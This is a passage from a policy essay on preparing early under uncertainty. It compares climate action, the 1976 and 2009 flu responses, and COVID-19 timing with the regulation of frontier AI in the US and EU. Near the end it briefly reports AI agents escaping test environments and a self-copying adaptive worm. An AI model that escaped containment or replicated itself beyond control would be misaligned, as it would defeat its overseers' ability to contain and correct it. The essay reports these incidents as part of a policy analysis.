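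Warming also happens slowly. Someone who took the slowdown as good news in 2013 could see the mistake within three years, during which the planet warmed by a small fraction of a degree. In Gan's scenario for AI, three quarters of the total danger falls within three months, which leaves much less time to wait and then correct course. But because CO₂ builds up slowly, governments pay for cuts decades before most of the benefits arrive. This makes early action on climate harder to justify to voters, even without the fossil-fuel industry's lobbying.

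Competition makes restraint difficult in both climate policy and AI, but in different ways. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* explains why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or where pollution is global. Each country would like the others to pay for the cuts. Yet a country that emits more gains little beyond cheaper energy, and most of each tonne of CO₂ that Germany avoids emitting stays out of the air whatever its rivals do. With AI, a rival may gain a lasting military or commercial advantage by building a powerful system first. If Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier, as Fist and colleagues estimate, someone else could build the same dangerous system during a two-year American pause.

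## What false alarms and neglect cost: the record of pandemic preparedness

Epidemics develop over weeks, while climate change takes decades, so public health officials soon learn whether they did too much or too little. American officials have done both. In 1976 they vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. In early 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic was starting, the national stockpile held only about 1% of the masks the government thought a severe pandemic would require.

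### The swine flu programme of 1976

Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, housed about 19,000 people in January 1976, roughly a third of them new recruits (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*). Most of the recruits who fell ill with flu had that winter's ordinary strain, but on February 10 the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified some samples as swine flu. The virus was similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* notes killed an estimated 546,000 Americans. Blood tests showed that the swine flu virus had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits, but nobody found a case in the surrounding towns.

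David Sencer was the CDC's director and Donald Millar ran the vaccination programme. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) recall that an advisory committee met on March 10 and noted that people under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. For once there was also time to make a vaccine before the flu season, but only if manufacturers started soon. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the next winter's supply and would normally now slaughter the roosters, after which they could not have resumed production for several months.

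One committee member wanted to stockpile the vaccine without giving it to anyone. The committee recommended immunisation anyway, and on March 13 Sencer asked the health secretary for enough vaccine for the whole population. He argued in his memo that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed and announced the programme alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines. Congress provided $137 million.

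Children did not respond to a single dose of the vaccine. Manufacturers refused to release it unless the government protected them from lawsuits, which made people suspect that something was wrong with it. In early August, Pennsylvania reported that men who had attended a convention in Philadelphia had died of what looked like flu. It was a new illness, Legionnaires' disease, but the scare helped push a liability law through Congress within a week. Soon after vaccination began that autumn, three elderly people died after visiting the same clinic. The press covered the deaths heavily, though investigators found no evidence that the vaccine had caused them.

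The programme ended because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and sometimes kill. The CDC's unusually thorough monitoring for side effects had found more cases among vaccinated people than chance would explain. On December 16, after ten weeks of vaccination and with no sign of swine flu spreading, officials stopped the vaccinations. A new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer the following February.

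*Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which comes to about 450 cases. A 1978 estimate of one death per two million implies a little over 20 deaths.

### Making the vaccine and giving it

That estimate comes from *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study that Califano commissioned from Neustadt, a political scientist, and Fineberg, a physician. In the chapter *Reflections*, they argue that Sencer's memo tied together two decisions with different deadlines. The decision to make vaccine was urgent because of the eggs, but the decision to inject it into people could have waited for a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

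Neustadt and Fineberg also wanted officials to state their assumptions at the start and to say what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead. Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, had asked Sencer essentially that question, but nobody answered it. Health officials refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic and told Ford only that one was possible. That was still true in July and August, so months without a case gave him no reason to reconsider.

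A partly invented example shows what separating the two decisions could gain or lose. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a pandemic that would kill 30,000 Americans, and that vaccinating 200 million people beforehand would prevent 18,000 of those deaths. The vaccine would kill 100 people, or one per two million vaccinated. Vaccinating at once would therefore save 900 lives on average and lose 100. Holding the vaccine back until a second outbreak would avoid the 100 deaths in the 95% of cases where no pandemic comes, which saves 95 lives on average. Holding back is better only if the delay would lose fewer than 1,900 lives in a pandemic, about a tenth of the 18,000 the vaccine could save.

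By December, after ten months without a new outbreak, the chance of a pandemic might have been 0.5%. If so, vaccinating everyone would have saved 90 lives on average and caused 100 deaths, so officials could have been right to stop vaccinating even if they had been right to start.

Some sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that their states could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak. Flu can cross a country faster than that, so a delay might well have lost more than a tenth of the protection. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who advised the government in 1976, worried about this, and he defends immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Judged only by deaths, his position was more reasonable than the programme's reputation suggests, and in March nobody knew about the side effect.

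Neustadt and Fineberg's strongest argument for holding back concerns the CDC's credibility. They argue that a pandemic was always less likely than not, so Sencer should have considered that the probable result was side effects and lawsuits with no pandemic to justify them. A television science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists trusted, and that it had now "lost its innocence". Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new.

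Sencer and Millar, whose own reputations were involved, maintain that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. The programme's direct cost was under $500 million in 2006 prices, far less than the cost of a pandemic. But they accept that the decision to begin immunisation on the basis of one outbreak deserves serious debate.

For AI, training inspectors and passing emergency powers would be like making the vaccine, and restricting models would be like giving it. An if-then commitment separates the two steps by making the restrictions depend on a specified condition.

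### The effect of the 2009 response on trust

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an H1N1 flu pandemic on June 11, 2009. It defines a pandemic by how widely a new virus spreads, and this one spread worldwide. But the pandemic was much milder than governments had feared, and many of the vaccines they ordered arrived after infections had peaked.

A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained of a "waste of large sums of public money" and "unjustified scares" (PACE, 2010). In the committee's report, *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010) also objects that the response distorted public health priorities. Officials did overestimate the severity of the pandemic, but calling it an unjustified scare goes too far. A later study led by the CDC estimated that the virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year.

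The best measurement of the damage to later vaccination comes from France, where the 2009 campaign vaccinated only about 8% of the population. *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France* describes disputes there over the campaign's cost, secretive purchasing and advisers' conflicts of interest. Family doctors also resented being excluded from the campaign. In *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France*, Verger, Fressard and colleagues (2018) used pharmacy records from a permanent sample of about 805,000 people to track seasonal flu vaccination, which protects against different strains.

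Vaccine uptake had been rising before the pandemic, and in most at-risk groups it rose by another 5–9% in the pandemic season. The next winter it fell by 12% among people aged 65 or over and by 13–25% in most groups of younger people with chronic illnesses. Part of this fall was a return to normal, but among people aged 65 or over, a 5% rise followed by a 12% fall left uptake about 8% below its level before the pandemic. It did not recover, and by 2015/16 only 48% of people in this age group were getting the vaccine, against a target of 75%.

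Verger and colleagues blame the decline on a long crisis of confidence that began with the 2009 campaign. The sudden break in the trend supports this, though the study has no comparison country that went without a campaign. Flu vaccination also declined over roughly the same years in the Netherlands, Spain and Canada, for reasons that may have differed. In France, uptake among people with coronary heart disease or liver disease rose by about 40% when the insurance fund began sending them free vaccine vouchers, more than the pandemic controversy had reduced it. New recommendations without new vouchers had no effect on uptake.

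Surveys show a loss of trust too. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 602 people in French-speaking Switzerland in spring 2009 and again a year later. Trust fell in seven of eight institutions, most of all in the WHO, the drug industry and medical organisations. Half of the second questionnaires asked about bird flu instead of swine flu, and the answers were much the same. This suggests that doubts about one alarm can spread to another.

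Some of the scepticism came before anyone could know how the pandemic would turn out. *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?* reports that over two-thirds of people in Britain thought the media were exaggerating in the pandemic's early stages, and that those who thought so were less willing to get vaccinated. Some people would disbelieve a government's warnings even if it avoided every false alarm.

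False alarms therefore seem to damage trust, sometimes for a long time. Their effect on budgets is less clear. Until the failure of 1976, the federal government mostly planned for flu pandemics only after a new virus appeared. It produced its first standing plan two years later.

### What a week's delay does

If 100 people have a disease and cases double every three days, ten doublings bring the total to about 102,000 in 30 days. A government that acts at that point faces five times as many cases as it would have a week earlier (about 20,000), and 25 times as many as two weeks earlier (about 4,000).

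Deaths lag behind infections, so someone who judges a fast-growing epidemic by its death count will badly underestimate it. Suppose that 1% of infected people die, three weeks after infection, and that infections double every three days. The first death then suggests that about 100 people had been infected three weeks earlier. Since then the total has doubled seven times, to about 12,800.

*Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* estimates that in Germany in early 2020, each infected person passed on the virus at a rate of 0.41 a day, while infected people recovered at a rate of 0.12 a day. The difference, 0.29, gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.29, or about 2.4 days. In a model of the Chinese outbreak reviewed in *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, acting five days earlier would have led to 40,991 cases by the end of April, and acting five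 days later to 351,874, nearly nine times as many.

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University published the best-known estimate for the United States in May 2020. They fitted a model of travel and infection in every US county to reported cases and deaths to estimate how far transmission fell after mid-March. They then reran it with the same falls happening sooner. In the model, acting one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 of the roughly 65,000 deaths reported by May 3, and acting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 54,000.

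These numbers depend on the assumption that people would have responded the same way to an earlier order. In early March few Americans knew anyone who was ill, so many might have ignored one. *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic* makes the same kind of assumption when it moves the American and British declines in transmission by five days. The count also stops on May 3, and some of the people saved by earlier action could have caught the virus after that. But the basic result doesn't depend much on these details, because a week matters a great deal in any model with fast early growth.

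*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders*, a study of actual orders, found that timing had only a modest effect when treated as a continuous scale, lengthening the time to the peak by about a day. However, regions that acted late took much longer to reach the peak. The time to a peak also doesn't measure its height, and if cases double every three days, even one more day of growth adds 26% to their number.

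Fast growth also removes most of the value of waiting for more information. Researchers sometimes recommend holding a measure in reserve while they learn about a disease. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* points out that when an epidemic grows as fast as COVID-19 did at first, there is "effectively no time to learn" before officials have to decide, though they can learn once they have slowed the spread.

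Early restrictions also harmed people. Cullinan (2026), in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*, reports on a commission that studied 20 countries' responses to COVID-19. In Ethiopia, Indonesia, Mozambique, Tanzania and Lebanon, limits on movement wiped out the incomes of millions of people who lived from day to day, and some households went hungry within days. Pei and colleagues' estimate doesn't include losses like these.

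### Panic, neglect and a first-place score

In 2009 the US stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 masks, and the government never replaced most of them. Budgets were tight after 2011, and the stockpile's managers prioritized drugs and vaccines against threats such as anthrax and smallpox, which no hospital would buy for itself. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile had about 12 million N95 masks and 30 million surgical masks. The health department thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

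Funding for preparedness rises during an outbreak and falls after it. Health officials call this the cycle of "panic and neglect", a phrase used in the title of a World Bank working group's 2017 report on paying for preparedness. One likely reason for the cycle is that voters reward relief more than prevention. It makes preparation more expensive and less reliable, because governments end up buying masks when everyone else wants them.

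Measures of readiness did not reveal the problem. In October 2019 the first Global Health Security Index, which Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative produced with the Economist Intelligence Unit, ranked the United States first of 195 countries, with 83.5 points out of 100. More than a million Americans later died of COVID-19. Laboratories, plans and legal powers counted heavily toward the score. The index also recorded Americans' poor access to health care, but only as one item among many.

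Researchers disagree about whether such scores have any value. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates, but found fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another. The commission Cullinan describes likewise found that countries with universal health care and trusted institutions did better. But a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*, which adjusted for countries' age structure and unreported deaths, found that countries with higher scores generally had lower mortality, though the United States was an exception.

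A rehearsal gave a more accurate picture of preparedness than the index. Between January and August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a flu pandemic starting in China. Its draft report, dated the same month as the index, described shortages of protective equipment and confusion over who was in charge. Officials had only a few months to fix these problems and left most of them unfixed. For AI, this suggests that practising a response will reveal more than counting the companies with a safety framework or the governments with a plan.

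### Funding in 2026

Interest declined in the same way after COVID-19. Cuts since January 2025 have taken an estimated $11.4 billion in pandemic response money from US states and localities, according to *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026), a critical analysis in the left-leaning outlet Truthout. The health department said it cancelled the grants because the pandemic was over.

In July 2026 the department's own agencies proposed a budget of $53.3 billion for 2027–29, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat (CIDRAP, *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*). Funding for the national stockpile would rise from $750 million in 2026 to $2.1 billion in 2027. Agencies always have reasons to ask for more, and one outside expert told CIDRAP that the document contains no cohesive plan. In October, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat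 preparedness as "biodefence", a part of national security instead of optional health spending (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). The executives' companies would gain from this, but it might also protect preparedness funding between outbreaks.

Governments have been more willing to declare support for pandemic preparedness than to fund it. The United Nations adopted a political declaration on preparedness with only three votes against (Cullinan, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*, 2026). But countries have still not finished the last part of the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which covers sharing samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines that result. They now aim to finish it by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS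 Annex*, 2026). The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February, while one estimate puts the cost of stopping new diseases from crossing over from animals at about $20 billion a year (Health Policy Watch, *The Crisis That Didn't Happen*, 2026).

Neglect has already done harm. By late September 2026, an outbreak of Bundibugyo, a rare type of Ebola with no licensed vaccine or treatment, had killed 3,924 people in eastern Congo.

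### Telling prevention from overreaction

Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister of Iceland, told a conference in Berlin that October that the success of prevention "is measured by the crisis that never happened". This is the preparedness paradox. If a measure works, the harm stays small, and people conclude they never needed the measure.

Suppose one forecaster says an outbreak will kill 1,000 people in a city if the mayor does nothing and 100 if the mayor closes schools. Another says it will kill 100 either way. The mayor closes the schools and 100 people die. Both forecasters predicted that death toll, so it can't show by itself whether the closure was worthwhile. If a similar city kept its schools open and lost 900 people, the first forecaster was probably right.

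An evaluator can also check the timing, since a measure can't explain why harm was absent before it began. By this test, the 1976 swine flu scare was a false alarm. The virus had gone months without spreading beyond Fort Dix before vaccination began, and it didn't spread in countries that vaccinated nobody. In 2009, vaccines came too late, and reached too few people in countries such as France, to explain why the pandemic was mild.

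The comparison is harder for 2020. Sweden avoided a strict lockdown, and its COVID-19 death rate by the end of that year was roughly ten times Norway's. Yet some estimates of excess deaths through 2022 put the two countries close together. Evaluators should therefore choose an end date before seeing the results. It also helps if forecasters publish two numbers in advance, one assuming the government acts and one assuming it doesn't.

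### Where AI differs from epidemics

Flu and coronaviruses have caused pandemics before, so researchers can estimate how likely another is. *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* cites a 2021 study that put the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at about 2% a year, and the chance of living through one at 38%. These figures don't agree, because a 2% annual chance would give a 78% chance over a 75-year life, and a 38% lifetime chance implies about 0.6% a year. But even this threefold gap is small compared with the uncertainty about AI catastrophes, which have no past cases to count.

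Health officials also know from past outbreaks roughly what to stockpile. Masks work against many airborne viruses, and the method for making vaccines in eggs changed little between 1968 and 1976. But defences that stop one AI model may do little against the next, especially if it is better at getting around them.

An outbreak multiplies while officials wait, and the same applies directly to an AI system that can copy itself, such as the adaptive worm that researchers demonstrated in June 2026. The number of copies can double in minutes instead of days, which would leave even less time to decide. The comparison applies less clearly to AI in general. Doubling a model's test score doesn't double the danger it poses, and job losses don't spread from one office to the next like an infection.

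AI safeguards are in one respect easier to study than lockdowns. No one can rerun 2020 without lockdowns, but a developer can test the same model with and without its safeguards. If the model gives a novice working instructions for making a dangerous virus without the safeguards but refuses with them, the safeguards have an effect, even if no attack ever happens. The test can't show whether anyone would have attempted an attack.

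## Who gains and who pays when governments act early

Governments often neglect preparation that would be worth its cost, as the US did with its mask stockpile before 2020. One reason is that the costs come soon and fall on people who notice them, while the benefits come later and go to people who may never notice them. If a testing rule keeps a dangerous AI model off the market, the developer can say what the delay cost, but nobody can identify the people the rule saved.

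The economist Mancur Olson explained the effect of this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would cost five companies $200 million each and save 300 million people $10 each. The public would gain $3 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has good reason to spend millions lobbying against it, while most citizens do nothing because each has only $10 at stake and can leave the work to others.

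The political scientist James Q. Wilson called the politics of such rules "entrepreneurial" because he thought they usually pass only when somebody takes up the public's cause and makes it newsworthy, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. AI doesn't fit this pattern perfectly, since some of the companies that would pay for the rules say they want them.

### Do voters reward preparation?

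Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared presidential election results in US counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Their model removes national swings and compares each county with itself over time, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican doesn't distort the result.

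When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserves the credit probably isn't the main explanation. Relief won votes only when it came as direct payments. Money for clearing a town's debris had no such effect, which suggests that voters were partly rewarding money they received themselves.

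Healy and Malhotra then estimated the return on preparedness spending. A 1% increase in spending over two presidential terms was associated with about 0.105% less damage in the next term. Spending averaged $670 million over two terms and damage averaged $47 billion per term, so an extra $6.7 million of spending corresponds to about $49.4 million less damage. Each extra dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in that one term. The benefit continues in later terms, but each term's benefit counts for about two-thirds as much as the one before, because flood defences wear out and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. Over all terms, the total benefit is about $15 per dollar spent.

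The 95% range around Healy and Malhotra's estimate runs from about $3 to $27 per dollar. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and they point out that the next project may be less valuable if the government has already built the best ones. Still, even $3 per dollar would make preparedness a good investment.

Later research suggests that voters do care about prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found in a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans that 69% would put prevention before relief, while 20% preferred the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention raised a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did. In actual votes between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness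 that legislatures had put to them, slightly more than the usual rate.

Both findings can be right, because people in the survey knew what the governor had done, whereas few voters in a real election know that their county received a flood control grant. Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators typically think their constituents care more about relief than preparedness.

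Living through a disaster doesn't seem to make people want more preparation. Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans for *Ready When the Big One Comes?* and found that those who had experienced extreme weather were no keener to invest in preparedness than others. Telling people what a measure costs and how much damage it prevents did change their support, to a similar extent in both parties. A politician who wants early rules on AI might therefore do better to explain what a particular rule would prevent than to wait for an incident to persuade voters. That is harder for AI than for a dam, because nobody can yet say how much damage a testing rule would prevent.

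### When governments do invest early

In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs examines when elected governments accept costs now for benefits much later. He identifies three obstacles from a history of pension policy in four countries. Voters may punish the government for the early costs. Politicians may doubt that the promised benefits will arrive. Interest groups, even when they care about the future, would rather shift a problem onto others than pay to solve it.

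That last hurdle explains a surprising difference between the United States and Britain, which both expected an ageing population to strain their state pensions. Jacobs (2008) notes in *The Politics of When* that Congress raised payroll taxes in 1977 to build a surplus for later pensioners. This was then the largest peacetime tax increase in US history. Congress imposed further tax rises and benefit cuts in 1983. Margaret Thatcher's government had a large majority and few institutional obstacles, but it mostly scheduled benefit cuts for future pensioners instead.

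Jacobs argues that groups accept the cost of an investment when they can't shift the problem onto others. By this argument, a system with more ways to block a law can make painful decisions more likely. Organised groups in the United States had many chances to block a plan that put the whole burden on them, whereas power in Britain was concentrated enough for the government to put most of the burden on future pensioners.

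The American investment did not last as long as planned. Officials expected the 1983 reform to keep the system solvent until 2060. In a 2014 lecture, Jonathan Boston, a New Zealand policy scholar, noted that the main fund was due to run out around 2033. He called the failure to act a classic example of short-term politics. Governments may have to repeat an early investment as conditions change.

Applied to AI, Jacobs's argument suggests that developers will resist early rules less if they expect to pay for the harm their models do. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would make preventing harm cheaper than paying for it, for developers as well as for the public, at least when developers could afford to pay.

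The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of early international action. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the treaty two years later, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

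Economics greatly strengthened the case for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports that the US government expected the treaty to cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. The United States would have benefited even by acting alone. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had disputed the science for years but accepted international limits in 1986. It faced the prospect of American rules that would not apply to its foreign rivals, and it could hope to sell substitutes.

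The treaty also gave countries that might have stayed out reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and from 1990 rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Governments could tighten existing limits as evidence arrived without ratifying a new treaty each time. They first agreed to halve CFC use, but rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

Frontier AI lacks the features that made it easy to phase out CFCs. Refrigerators can use other coolants, but there is no obvious substitute for a more capable AI model. Giving up CFCs also didn't give rivals a military advantage, and scientists could measure the ozone hole, whereas the gravest AI risks remain forecasts. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules and its way of tightening limits are still worth copying, particularly for the specialised chips that frontier developers need.

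### Laws made after disasters

If early action is so hard, governments may write most of their rules after something has gone wrong. Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, thinks such laws tend to be bad. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she studied the law Congress passed in July 2002, about a month after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud. One provision barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited. Most of the studies Romano reviewed had found that such services did not make audits worse.

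Romano argues that lawmakers in a crisis have to act before anyone understands what happened, so they adopt ideas that advocates already had. The resulting law is hard to repeal. She recommends that laws passed in a crisis expire unless Congress renews them.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that if legislators don't pass a law during a crisis, they often pass none at all. He applies Olson's argument to finance. Banks lobby all the time, while investors are scattered and take notice only after losing money. A crisis briefly gives reformers the advantage, but when attention fades, the industry gets regulators to soften the rules. An expiry date would therefore help the industry, because it would still be lobbying when the law came up for renewal.

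The history of drug safety supports parts of both arguments. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and the deaths prompted it to pass one in 1938, as Coffee would expect. The law required companies to show the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. But lawmakers had debated the bill for five years, which answers much of Romano's objection to haste.

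For AI, this is a reason to draft and debate bills during calm periods even if they are unlikely to pass. After a serious incident, legislators will probably use whatever drafts are ready, so the quality of those drafts matters. But this plan still depends on a disaster to prompt action, and it won't help if society can't recover from the first one.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 was an attempt to act before any such disaster. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued if a developer's violation led to serious harm. OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

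Governor Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size instead of by how people used them, and that it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argued around that time that people who want evidence-based rules should say what evidence would trigger them. It suggested that those who refuse may want no regulation at all. Asking them to name that evidence seems fair, although a legislator could reasonably answer that nobody yet knew which measurements to use.

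A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It dropped the vetoed bill's compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. New York enacted a broadly similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

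SB 53 imposed smaller costs on the companies than the other Californian bill and met less resistance, much as Olson would predict. SB 53 also fits Casper and colleagues' case for starting with rules that produce evidence. But a company can comply with it by publishing a weak plan and following it.

### Washington and Brussels

Much of the industry would prefer one federal law to many state laws, and some of it would prefer no such laws at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to look for ways to withhold some federal funds from states with laws the administration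 considered burdensome.

The Great American AI Act, proposed on June 4, 2026, offered a more balanced trade. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected. Their objections are understandable, since states would lose powers they already have in exchange for federal audits that a later administration might carry out half-heartedly.

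The European Union has had a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, since 2024 but has hesitated to apply it. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because technical standards weren't ready. Such a delay benefits companies that have not prepared and penalises those that have already paid to comply.

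The proposal left the timetable for general-purpose models largely unchanged. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after agents from both companies had escaped test environments. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. Even so, Europe already had a law under which it could respond, while Congress still had to write one.

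### What followed the summer's incidents

Bills came quickly after the Hugging Face break-in. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on July 23 that a new House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The FRONTIER Act followed within weeks. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) describes Representative Suhas Subramanyam's effort to add containment rules to it and have a committee take it up in September.

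People inside the industry also asked for action. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

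By then, according to a report cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse), senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. Bullis counted dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). But McDaniel warned that legislation might not pass quickly (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026), and none of these bills appears to have become federal law by early December.

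Wilson's account fits these months fairly well. The break-in and the resignation gave lawmakers events to point to, and several tried to take the lead on the issue. But the incidents did little visible damage, so there was no group of victims to keep up the pressure, and Congress had an election in November.

Amodei set out a more detailed plan that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*.

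Sacks described the fears about AI as "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability to discipline developers, without a system of government approval. Constantin notes that Europe's strict liability rules start on December 9, 2026.

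California's November suit against OpenAI over the July break-in is close to what Sacks describes, because it uses the courts after the event. It also fits Healy and Malhotra's findings about relief, since an attorney general gets a visible opponent and a public result by suing after an incident, but not by quietly preventing one. The suit could still help prevent incidents if other developers improve their safeguards to avoid being sued.

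### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Critics on the left, as well as Sacks, accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed a slowdown. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is wrong to oppose regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

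Whether a rule helps incumbents depends on its details. If testing costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Requiring tests of every developer would therefore favour the largest, while requiring them only of frontier developers would not. A compulsory wait between models lets rivals catch up if it applies only to the leader, but if every company waits equally long at each step, the gaps between them stay roughly the same, which benefits whoever is ahead.

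| Policy | Who pays most | Who could profit |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | People exposed to any harm | Developers and investors who want quick releases |
| Testing for every developer | Small developers | Large developers and testing firms |
| Testing for frontier models only | The largest developers | Smaller rivals and testing firms |
| Equal waiting time for all | Customers, and rivals trying to catch up | The current leader |
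| Liability after harm | Developers whose fault victims can prove | Lawyers and insurers |

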